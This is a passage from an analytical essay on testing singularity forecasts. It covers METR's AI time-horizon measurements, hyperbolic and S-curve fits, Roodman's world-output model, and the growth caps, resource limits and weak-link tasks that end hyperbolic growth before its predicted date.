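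The analyst warned against taking this number literally. Opus 4.5 starts ahead of the testers on short tasks, and its lead shrinks slowly as tasks get longer because its curve is only slightly steeper than theirs. The logarithm of the length at which the two curves cross is the initial lead divided by the difference in steepness. When that difference is close to zero, the crossing point is enormous and very sensitive to error. If the difference were twice as large, the logarithm would be half as large, and the horizon would be the square root of 444 billion minutes, or about 15 months.

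At a length of 844,000 years, both curves give a chance of success of a few in a million, so the two contestants are about equally certain to fail.

If the two curves had been exactly parallel, the horizon would have been infinite. That would have been a real but limited milestone, because the AI would have been more reliable than a particular group of contractors at every task length on the fitted curves. It would also have depended on how hard those contractors tried. The fitted human curve puts their chance of completing a 16-hour task at 22%. If better-motivated people would manage 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure would fall to 36 minutes, even though the AI's performance would be the same.

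### A test that runs out of long tasks

An infinite horizon could also appear because the test is too easy. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. None took more than 30 hours. If a system passed every attempt at all 228, the best-fitting h would be infinite, because a larger h would always make a perfect score more probable. The data would show only that the system can do tasks of up to 30 hours.

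The estimates become unreliable before a system gets that far. In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much the results for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, depend on choices in the analysis.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Other reasonable curves | as low as about 8 hours |
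| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The strangest result is in the second row, where a better record on easy tasks shortens the system's 50% horizon by three hours. The logistic curve doesn't easily fit occasional failures on very easy tasks, so these failures flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing them makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. Near the limit of the test, the 50% horizon therefore depends on more than how good the system is.

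METR had also just corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to a quarter. But it considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

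### The latest values

METR published a new version of the test on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in the spring of 2025.

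The trend is more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Such an error would not affect the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

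The new test also includes work that a computer can't easily grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes an exercise where AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. Still, the best systems had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. If these comparisons are roughly right, a system could reach an infinite horizon on tidy software tasks while its horizon on messier work was still only days long.

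### Changing the unit

An analyst can test for an infinity of this kind by restating the forecast:

1. Before doing any algebra, choose another quantity that somebody would notice or pay for.
2. Rewrite the forecast in terms of that quantity.
3. Find its value at t*.
4. Ask whether the world could be in that state.

The new quantity has to be more than a rescaled version of the old one. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its staff maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. Measuring in the maintainers' hours would therefore make horizons much shorter, but an infinite horizon would still be infinite. Replacing the horizon with the success rate on tasks of a fixed length removes the infinity.

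The fourth step is needed because there is always a transformation that hides an infinity. If A goes to infinity, for example, 1/A goes to zero. In the 1960 population formula, the reciprocal of population is proportional to the amount of land per person, which reaches zero at t*. Zero is finite, but people can't exist without any room, so the forecast is still impossible in the new unit.

| What becomes infinite | Restated as | Value at t* | Possible? |
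|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of sorting a parcel correctly | Success rate | 100% | Yes, for a limited set of parcels |
| 50% time horizon | Success rate on month-long tasks | At least 50% | Yes |
| Prices in a hyperinflation | What a banknote will buy | Nothing | Yes |
| World population | Land per person | None | No |
| Efficiency of AI software | Computation needed for an hour's worth of research | None | No |

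In the first three rows, only the measure becomes infinite. The event can still matter, since people can lose savings held in the currency. In the last two rows, changing the unit doesn't remove the infinity, and an assumption of the model must fail before t*.

The result applies only to the quantity tested. An infinite time horizon would be harmless in this sense because the infinity comes from the measure. But a system that had one might also speed up AI research, and a model of that research could contain a separate infinity that fails the test.

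Choosing the quantity in the first step also takes judgment, because AI forecasters have nothing like the coordinate-free measure of curvature that physicists could use at the Schwarzschild horizon. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every available scale can rank AI systems, but none has units of equal size like the degrees on a thermometer. Without equal units, claims about how fast capability is growing have no definite meaning.

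Human time doesn't measure difficulty in equal units either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time for the horizon doesn't necessarily mean that the systems are improving at a constant rate.

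The scale also has an upper limit, with or without a singularity. A working life is about 80,000 hours, and METR couldn't time one person on a task longer than that. A horizon of one 40-hour week would reach 80,000 hours after 11 doublings, or in a little over three years at the present pace. Well before then, METR would need another way to measure the difficulty of its tasks.

Forecasts about tasks of a definite length avoid most of these problems. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. A horizon that started at one working week and doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length in about seven months. Either forecast could be wrong, but an employer could check both, and neither requires deciding whether the horizon will ever be infinite.

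## Third check: whether the data support a singularity and a date

Nobody has data from the moment a quantity becomes infinite, so a singularity date always comes from fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Even if the fit looks excellent, the data may not support the singularity or its date. A curve with no singularity may fit just as well, or a hyperbola may fit best but with a very wide range of possible dates.

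### How analysts estimate t*

When r is 2, the reciprocal of the quantity falls in a straight line, and an analyst can estimate the date by extending the line to zero. When r is unknown, a common method is to try a series of candidate dates. For each date, the analyst plots the logarithm of the quantity against the logarithm of the time left until that date, fits a straight line, and records how far the data lie from it. The date with the smallest errors is the estimate. Roodman suspects that von Foerster's team, working in the age of the slide rule, chose their date informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

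Very different curves start out alike. The three in this table all begin at 100 and initially grow at 7% a year. The S-curve levels off at 1,000.

| Years elapsed | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbola (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 115 | 115 | 116 |
| 5 | 141 | 142 | 154 |
| 10 | 195 | 201 | 333 |
| 14 | 248 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 30 | 534 | 817 | past t* |

With measurement errors of 5%, nobody could tell the curves apart after two years. After fourteen years, the S-curve and the exponential still differ by only 7%, and the hyperbola would reach infinity in less than three and a half months.

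Even someone who knew that the growth was hyperbolic could be badly wrong about the date. Suppose the only measurements are 100 at the start and 154 five years later. Hyperbolas with different values of r can pass exactly through both points, but they reach infinity after about 14 years if r = 2, 26 years if r = 1.5, and 120 years if r = 1.1. More measurements help, because r controls how sharply the curve bends between them. But noise also changes how the data bend, so a few unusually high or low values at the end can make the estimated date too early or too late.

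### Roodman's 2047

Roodman's study of world output is the most careful attempt to deal with these problems. Most earlier authors had drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated each miss as a separate error. In reality a plague or an early invention changes everything that comes after it, so Roodman built the shocks into the growth process:

dA = (kA^r + δA) dt + random shocks

Here A is gross world product, and δ allows for decay, such as lost knowledge. The typical size of the shocks rises with A, by a rule Roodman chose partly because it keeps the equation solvable. The model predicts each observation from the one before, which suits a series whose first two points are 5,000 years apart and whose last two are nine years apart.

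The model gives an r of 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05, when fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman used the fitted model to simulate thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. Some explode thousands of years before the present, and others have not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. A statistical test also firmly rejects the hypothesis that the economy's average growth rate stayed the same throughout.

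In simulations starting from 2019, output on the median path reaches infinity in 2047, plus or minus 16 years. That margin is the 95% confidence range for the median date, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the simulated paths reach infinity between 2031 and 2063. Under the model, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

### What the tiny probability leaves out

Such a probability deserves suspicion. In the fitted model, feedback outweighs decay whenever world output is above roughly $69 million a year, about a millionth of its 2019 level. Because the model holds k and r constant, a simulated economy in practice avoids the explosion only if random shocks shrink it about a millionfold. World population stopped following its hyperbola without any such collapse, when the feedback from size to growth weakened.

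In a footnote to his plain-language account, Roodman says that the simulations cover the randomness of history and the imprecision of the fitted numbers, but not doubt about whether the model has the right structure. That doubt is far larger than the uncertainty they cover. If there is a 1% chance that the feedback will weaken for good before output explodes, then the chance of no explosion is at least 1%, not 1 in 10⁶⁹.

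Roodman also tested his model by fitting it only to the data before each of fourteen dates from 1600 to 2019, then simulating output forward to that date. If the model were right, actual output would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the simulated range, and each result would be independent of the others. But output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and the four values since 1990 were all low. Growth in the 19th century was therefore surprisingly fast given the earlier data, and recent growth has been surprisingly slow. Roodman concludes that the model captures the long-run acceleration but can't fully accommodate something as sudden as the industrial revolution.

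The recent shortfall matters most for the date. At 2019's level of output, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth averaged 3.5% between 2010 and 2019.

### A date that moves

If growth is truly hyperbolic, an analyst can calculate the date of the singularity from r and the growth rate in any period. The next table does this with Roodman's output series and his r of 1.55, counting from the middle of each period.

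| Period | Growth per year | Implied t* |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 2061 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 1978 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 2034 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.8% | 1999 |
| 1973–1990 | 3.1% | 2040 |
| 1990–2010 | 3.4% | 2053 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5% | 2066 |

If growth had been hyperbolic, every row would show the same singularity date. A forecaster in 1973 who relied on the previous two decades would have expected infinite output before the end of the century. In the roughly 50 years since then, the predicted date has moved 67 years later.

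Roodman's full model changes its answer less, because it uses the whole series, but the date still depends on which data go in:

| Data | r | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 1.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with annual values after 1950 | 1.43 | 2073 |
| Output from 1 million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 1.63 | 2041 |
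| The same, with annual values after 1950 | 1.52 | 2060 |
| Preferred series, stopped in 2000 | 1.60 | 2031 |
| Another economist's output series, stopped in 2000 | 1.52 | 2022 |
| World population | 1.56 | 2175 |
| Output per person | 2.70 | 2028 |

If the preferred series stops in 2000, the model predicts an explosion 31 years later. Extending the series to 2019 puts the explosion 28 years after 2019, so the predicted event came only three years closer in 19 years.

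The last two rows raise a different problem. Roodman shows that if every quantity in an economy feeds the others, all of them should reach infinity at the same time. Output is population times output per person, yet separate fits to the three series give dates as far apart as 2028 and 2175. The fit for output per person is particularly poor. When Roodman simulated it from 10,000 BCE, the median history reached infinity by 6600 BCE.

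### Did growth really rise with size?

All of this assumes a long-run acceleration to extrapolate. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the evidence is good enough to show one. He examined the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy (r = 2 in the growth equation) from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. The economist Michael Kremer made this claim in a 1993 paper, and AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes the same pattern in a different set of estimates.

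Garfinkel found very little support for it. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth explains the data at least as well. A single transition involves no singularity and gives no reason to expect another acceleration.

Roodman's results support Garfinkel on strict proportionality, since an r of 1.55 is about nine standard errors below 2. But as Roodman pointed out in reply, any r above 1 produces a singularity. Whether the curve reaches infinity depends on whether the growth rate rose with size at all, and showing that it did not rise in proportion to size doesn't settle that.

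Garfinkel's criticism of the data is harder to answer. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman took his early population figures from the same tradition. He also had to fill in income per person for most dates before 1500, which he did by assuming that it rose with population.

An error in a single ancient population estimate could make growth appear to accelerate. Roodman's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in 1 CE and 438 million in 1500. With those figures, population doubled about every 1,900 years before 1 CE and about every 1,100 years afterward. If the true figure for 1 CE was 252 million, or 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,700 and 1,900 years, and the apparent acceleration disappears. An error of that size is within the uncertainty for that year, which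 a historical database that Roodman uses puts at 75% either way.

Garfinkel fitted an equation to population estimates up to 1700 and got a range for r of about 0.8 to 1.5. This range includes exponential growth (r = 1) and stops just short of Roodman's estimate. Data from before the industrial revolution therefore can't show whether growth was faster than exponential, even if the data are accurate.

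In reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show much. But he thought the alternative, a history of three exponential phases (foraging, farming and industry), fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, even though it has more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and so should fit better. Garfinkel answered that there is no reason to expect a tidy curve during a transition. *A note on historical economic growth* reviews the dispute and calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

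Phases don't necessarily rule out a singularity either. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modeled economic history as a series of exponential phases, each with much faster growth than the last, and suggested that output in the next one would double in a matter of days. Roodman notes that if such phases kept arriving faster and faster, they would lead to a singularity.

The ancient data seem too weak either to establish a law, as Garfinkel argues, or to refute one, as Christiano argues. Neither position gives much support to the 2047 date. The old figures mainly affect the estimate of r, and the data since 1950, which are good, have not followed the curve.

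### A hyperbola through the time horizons

AI forecasters have far better data than historians of the ancient world, but only a few years of it. In 2025, soon after METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5, one analyst fitted hyperbolas to METR's time horizons. He tried several values of r, because the data did not determine it, and got a different singularity date for each:

| r | Singularity date |
|---|---|
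| 2 | 6 November 2025 |
| 1.5 | 6 May 2026 |
| 1.33 | 15 November 2026 |
| 1.25 | 29 May 2027 |
| 1.2 | 11 December 2027 |

He preferred the first three because he thought a system able to do month-long tasks should be only a few months away from doing tasks of any length. He said that an infinite horizon would not be a technological singularity. But he reported that the hyperbolas fitted much better than an exponential, and took this as a reason to expect faster progress.

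Another analyst checked the code and found that the comparison was unfair. The first analyst had fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both by squared error in hours. This matters because the horizons range from two seconds to two hours. In plain time, a tenfold overestimate of GPT-2's two-second horizon is a miss of 18 seconds, while a 10% error on a two-hour horizon is a miss of 12 minutes, which counts 1,600 times as much after squaring. On a logarithmic scale, the tenfold error is much larger. A curve fitted to logarithms will therefore nearly always have a larger squared error in hours than one fitted to the horizons directly.

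With r = 1.5, the hyperbola's total error was 0.21 and the exponential's was 1.29. When the second analyst fitted the exponential in the same way as the hyperbola, its error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fit better when both were fitted to logarithms. The first analyst acknowledged the mistake and corrected his post.

In the original results, the fit kept improving as r approached 1, until r was about 1.025. This was a warning sign because a hyperbola with r just above 1 and a distant t* is almost the same curve as an exponential, so the procedure was drifting toward the exponential by itself.

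The reply did not establish that growth is exponential. Its author also tried a double exponential, which speeds up forever but has no singularity, and an S-curve. By eye, both fitted as well as the exponential, although the double exponential implies much faster future growth and the S-curve much slower.

### What the horizons did next

Three of the five dates have passed, and measured horizons are still finite. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026, five days after the third date. Faisal reports that the exponential trend still holds.

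The curves also gave predictions for the months before their singularities. The original post lists how long before t* each hyperbola passes a horizon of one month. If we take that month to be METR's working month of 167 hours, the whole curve is fixed, and we can calculate what each one predicted for later systems.

| | November 2025 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, r = 2 | past t* | past t* | past t* |
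| Hyperbola, r = 1.5 | 6 hours | 21 hours | past t* |
| Hyperbola, r = 1.33 | 5 hours | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Hyperbola, r = 1.25 | 5 hours | 8 hours | 100 hours |
| Hyperbola, r = 1.2 | 4 hours | 7 hours | 55 hours |
| Corrected exponential | 4 hours | 6 hours | 17 hours |
| METR's measurement | 5 hours | 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The measurements are for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which was in use by September 2026. They come from different versions of METR's test, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

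The hyperbolas with early singularity dates failed completely. But the exponential was too low every time, and in September the hyperbola with r = 1.2 was closer than the exponential. Other forecasters who relied on steady growth also predicted too little. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

The exponential fell short because growth had sped up beyond the fitted rate, which alone would be consistent with a hyperbola. *METR Time Horizons*, written after METR enlarged its test in January 2026, estimates that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the speed-up partly to a temporary cause, a rapid rise in spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold a year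 is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure Faisal reports for November. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, but it apparently didn't over most of 2026. This is only modest evidence for two exponential phases, because both estimates average over many systems and would be slow to reflect a new acceleration.

The scale may explain some of the earlier acceleration. Between about 2023 and the end of 2024, the best systems passed through the 2-to-30-minute range, where Nguyen and Fithian found almost no rise in difficulty. The horizon could therefore have risen quickly without unusually fast progress. Someone fitting a hyperbola would have read this acceleration as a sign of an approaching singularity.

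The newest points influence t* the most and are also the least certain, because even the enlarged test in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had few tasks hard enough to challenge the latest systems.

### The same horizons with a ceiling

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) used almost the same data to argue for the opposite conclusion. It fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per year starts to slow down, was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

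The S-curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which means the S-curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by 18. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, while the S-curve was fitted to minimize errors in plain time, and the paper scored both curves on those errors. The same mismatch has now made an exponential look worse than both a curve that goes to infinity and one that levels off.

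An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best systems had horizons of about one and a half to two hours in June 2025, which implies a ceiling of three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 systems, exceeded that ceiling in November 2025.

The paper's main model treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning skills that companies began to train into their systems in 2024. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last of them flattens. A straight line on a logarithmic plot may therefore come from a series of separate technologies, each of which eventually stops improving.

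This model stays close to METR's older trend, with its seven-month doubling time, until about July 2026 and then levels off. Horizons have kept growing since, faster than either the model or the older trend predicted. The model allows for continued growth if another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning arrives, so the result is stronger evidence against the predicted plateau than against the idea of a relay. The authors had presented the plateau as a plausible alternative to show how fragile such forecasts are, and the following months proved them right about that fragility.

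### One series out of five

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) dates the singularity to a specific millisecond in 2034 and includes a countdown clock. The essay is partly a joke, but it explains a real difficulty better than many serious forecasts.

Pedersen collected five measures of AI progress:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
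- the time between major releases
- the share of code written by AI
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behavior.

He fitted each of the five series with a hyperbola, k/(t* − t) + c, which is nearly a straight line when t* is very distant. When he searched for the single date that best fitted all five, the errors kept shrinking as the date moved further away, so the best date was always the last one he had let the computer try. He concludes that this date reflects the limit of the search rather than a singularity.

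Pedersen then examined each series separately. For four of them, the best date was again at the edge of the range. Only the count of research papers had a best date in the middle, and that date became the forecast. Removing this series moved the date back to the edge, while removing any other left it unchanged. A reader later pointed out that three of the exam scores were wrong, but correcting them did not change the date at all. Pedersen concludes that only human excitement about AI is heading for a singularity.

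A finite best-fit date for a singularity shows only that the series curves upward. For example, a quantity that doubles every year could measure 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The hyperbola 12/(4 − t) − 2 passes through all three points but reaches infinity in year 4, when the real quantity is 16. Pedersen compared his hyperbola with a straight line but not with an exponential, which might have fitted the paper counts at least as well. And with five series to choose from, one may curve upward by chance.

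The four straight lines are weak evidence too. Exam scores can't exceed 100%, so they could never have grown to infinity. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The share of code had only two data points, and such a hyperbola can pass through both.

### Testing a date

An analyst with a series and a suspected singularity can test the date in four steps.

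1. **Fit rival curves.** Include an exponential, an S-curve, an exponential whose rate changes once, and a curve that accelerates forever without a singularity, such as a double exponential. Fit and score all of them in the same way. Logarithms are usually the better choice if errors are proportional to size. A curve with more adjustable numbers should have to win by more.

2. **Profile t*.** Fix the date, refit everything else including r, and record the error. Repeat this for dates from next year to several centuries away, and plot the error against the date. A sharp valley means that the data identify a date. Often the error rises steeply on the near side and stays flat on the far side, in which case the data rule out early dates and say nothing about late ones. With 15 data points and independent errors, an approximate 95% range contains every date whose sum of squared errors is within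 29% of the smallest. If the range has no upper end, the data don't support a singularity over an exponential.

3. **Refit with the latest points removed.** Drop the last year of data, then the last two, and so on, and see how the estimate of t* changes. If the growth is hyperbolic, the estimates should settle down as data accumulate. If the singularity stays about thirty years away whenever the series ends, the curve is probably the wrong one. Dropping single points or whole series shows whether one of them is responsible for the date.

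4. **Test on data held back.** Choose a cut-off before fitting anything, fit the curves to the earlier data, and compare their predictions with the rest. The held-back data should be the most recent, since almost any smooth curve can fill a gap between two neighboring points. Score the growth rate as well as the level.

Anyone can run the fourth step on the time horizons over the coming year. The two remaining hyperbolas reach infinity on 29 May and 11 December 2027. If the time horizon instead doubles every 3.6 months, starting from 40 hours in November 2026, it will be about 130 hours on the first date and 460 hours on the second.

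## Fourth check: where the model stops applying before the date

A hyperbolic model of a quantity that cannot become infinite must fail before t*, but it may stay accurate until just before then. An analyst therefore looks for the cut-off where the model stops applying and works out which predictions come before it. Sometimes nothing in the equation indicates the cut-off. The classical law of radiation, for example, does not contain Planck's constant, which is needed to calculate where the law fails. Even then, an analyst can try several cut-offs and see which predictions change.

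### A cap on the growth rate

If a quantity follows the growth equation with r = 2 and has a singularity 20 years away, then after t years it is 20/(20 − t) times its starting size. Its growth rate is 1/(20 − t) per year, which starts at 5%.

Now suppose the quantity can never double in less than a year. Doubling every year takes a continuous growth rate of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. The hyperbola reaches that rate 1/0.693, or about 1.44, years before year 20, so the cap takes effect at year 18.6, when the quantity is 13.9 times its starting size. It then doubles every year, and at year 20, when the original model predicts infinity, it is 38 times its starting size.

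| Fastest possible doubling | Year the cap takes effect | Size then | Size at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5.6 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 1 year | 18.6 | 13.9 | 38 |
| 1 month | 19.9 | 166 | 452 |
| 1 day | 19.996 | 5,063 | 13,764 |

With a cap of one doubling a year, or any looser cap, the quantity reaches ten times its starting size at year 18, exactly as it would with no cap. Ignoring the cap therefore gives the right date for when growth becomes dramatic, but could give an estimate of how large the quantity gets that is wrong by orders of magnitude. If the cap is loosened from one doubling a year to one a month, it takes effect only 1.3 years later, but the quantity is twelve times as large at year 20.

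The date is reliable only if the cap on the growth rate is far above today's rate. If the quantity can't double in less than ten years, growth barely accelerates, and the quantity doesn't surge around year 20.

Each number in the last column of the table is 2.72 times the one beside it, for a reason that applies to every hyperbola. The growth rate multiplied by the time left is always 1/(r − 1). If the cap takes effect at a growth rate of g, the time left is 1/((r − 1)g). Exponential growth at rate g for that long multiplies the size by e to the power g × 1/((r − 1)g), and g cancels:

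size at t* = e^(1/(r−1)) × size when the cap takes effect.

The multiplier is 2.72 for r = 2, about 6.2 for Roodman's 1.55, and 148 for r = 1.2. The quantity's size when the cap takes effect also depends on r. Since the growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1), raising the cap tenfold makes that size 10 times as large if r is 2, 100 times if r is 1.5, and 100,000 times if r is 1.2. The closer r is to 1, the less a forecaster can say about that size without knowing the cap.

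### Ceilings and speed limits

Some limits apply to the size itself or the amount a process can add each year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes how each kind changes the curve's shape. The last column below follows from the same argument as the rule for capped growth rates.

| What has a limit | Growth afterward | Size at t* compared with when the limit takes effect |
|---|---|---|
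| Size | None | The same |
| Amount added per year | Linear | r/(r − 1) times as large |
| Growth rate | Exponential | e^(1/(r−1)) times as large |

For r = 2 the multipliers are 1, 2 and 2.72, so at t* the kind of limit matters less than when it takes effect. After t*, the kind of limit matters much more. If the limit takes effect at year 18.6 in the example, the quantity at year 30 is 14 times its starting size with a ceiling, 124 times with linear growth, and nearly 39,000 times with exponential growth.

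Real limits usually set in gradually. Suppose crowding slows growth by 1% at 1% of the ceiling, by 50% at half the ceiling, and so on. With a ceiling of 100 times the starting size, this delays the steep rise in the example by about a year. The quantity reaches 50 times its starting size at year 20.5 instead of 19.6, and 90 times at year 21.1 instead of 19.8.

For AI research, Ord expects several limits in succession. At first, human researchers set the pace and progress is exponential. As AI takes over the work, each round of research gets shorter and growth speeds up. Eventually the rounds reach a minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability levels off. This could happen well below the limits of intelligence, for example because one type of chip or one approach to training cannot be improved further.

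Ord also points out that a hyperbola may stop applying before the predicted date, but after the quantity has already become very large. In the example, the quantity grows to a hundred times its starting size in 19.8 years, whereas exponential growth at the initial 5% rate would take 92 years.

### Delays in building and adoption

New technology takes time to build and spread. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives several historical examples. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity didn't overtake steam as a source of power in the US economy until 1920. Electric lighting and the personal computer each took 30 years to reach half of households. Electricity's largest effects on productivity took 40 years to appear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the more recent example of self-driving cars,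 which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

Such a delay rules out infinity, as the theory of generation time shows, but it caps the growth rate only if each trip around the feedback loop also has a limited effect. If a trip takes at least a year and can at most double the quantity, the quantity can double at most once a year. A technology that takes 30 years to spread doesn't by itself limit the economy to one doubling every 30 years. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman, because many technologies were spreading at once.

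An analyst should also check whether the fitted curve already includes the delay. The record of economic growth includes electricity's four decades of slow adoption, so a curve fitted to that record allows for them. That allowance becomes unreliable when the curve predicts doublings much faster than any in the data. In the example, the doubling that begins at year 16 takes two years, which leaves little time to plan, build and connect a power station.

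### Energy and materials

Physical limits are often enormous, but a hyperbola reaches them quickly. The world uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the earth intercepts almost 9,000 times as much in sunlight. If energy use grew in proportion to the quantity in the example, it would equal all of that sunlight less than a day before t* and the sun's entire output about 33 microseconds before t*. Ord notes that expansion beyond the solar system would be slow and at best cubic, because the speed of light limits how fast the occupied region can grow.

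These limits show that the infinity is impossible, but they give little indication of when growth will slow. How fast people can build power stations, mines and factories is likely to limit growth much sooner. If energy supply can't double in less than ten years and efficiency doesn't improve, the first row of the table of caps applies, and the quantity is only 3.8 times its starting size at year 20. Better efficiency would loosen that cap.

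Finite stocks behave differently because they limit total use up to a given date. In the example, the total by year t is 20 × ln(20/(20 − t)) years' worth of use at the starting rate. A material with a 20-year supply at that rate runs out at year 12.6, one with a 40-year supply at year 17.3, and one with a 100-year supply at year 19.9, about seven weeks before t*. Recycling and substitutes would postpone these dates. A reserve that would last a long time at today's rate of use is therefore poor evidence that growth can continue to t*, though it may well last through most of the rise.

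### Tasks that hold back the whole

A single slow step, which economists call a weak link, can limit an entire economy however fast everything else improves. One example is the rubber seal that failed in the cold in 1986, causing the space shuttle Challenger to break apart.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this idea. They treat the economy as a collection of tasks and use an elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and infinite output from some of them still leaves total output finite. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

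(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table gives the result for different shares and elasticities.

| Share of GDP with infinite productivity | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (all cognitive labor) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% larger if σ is 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a later calculation in which replacing all cognitive labor, counted as half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19%. That matches the formula for σ = 0.2. At σ = 1, every entry in the table would be infinite. The height again depends heavily on σ, which nobody knows precisely.

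The history of computing is probably the strongest evidence for a low σ. Conversable Economist recounts that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year. Something other than computation must have limited growth.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If automation continues as it has since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. In May 2026, Jones presented newer runs in which growth in the fast case is 13% in 2040, and he summarized that growth could explode, "but slowly".

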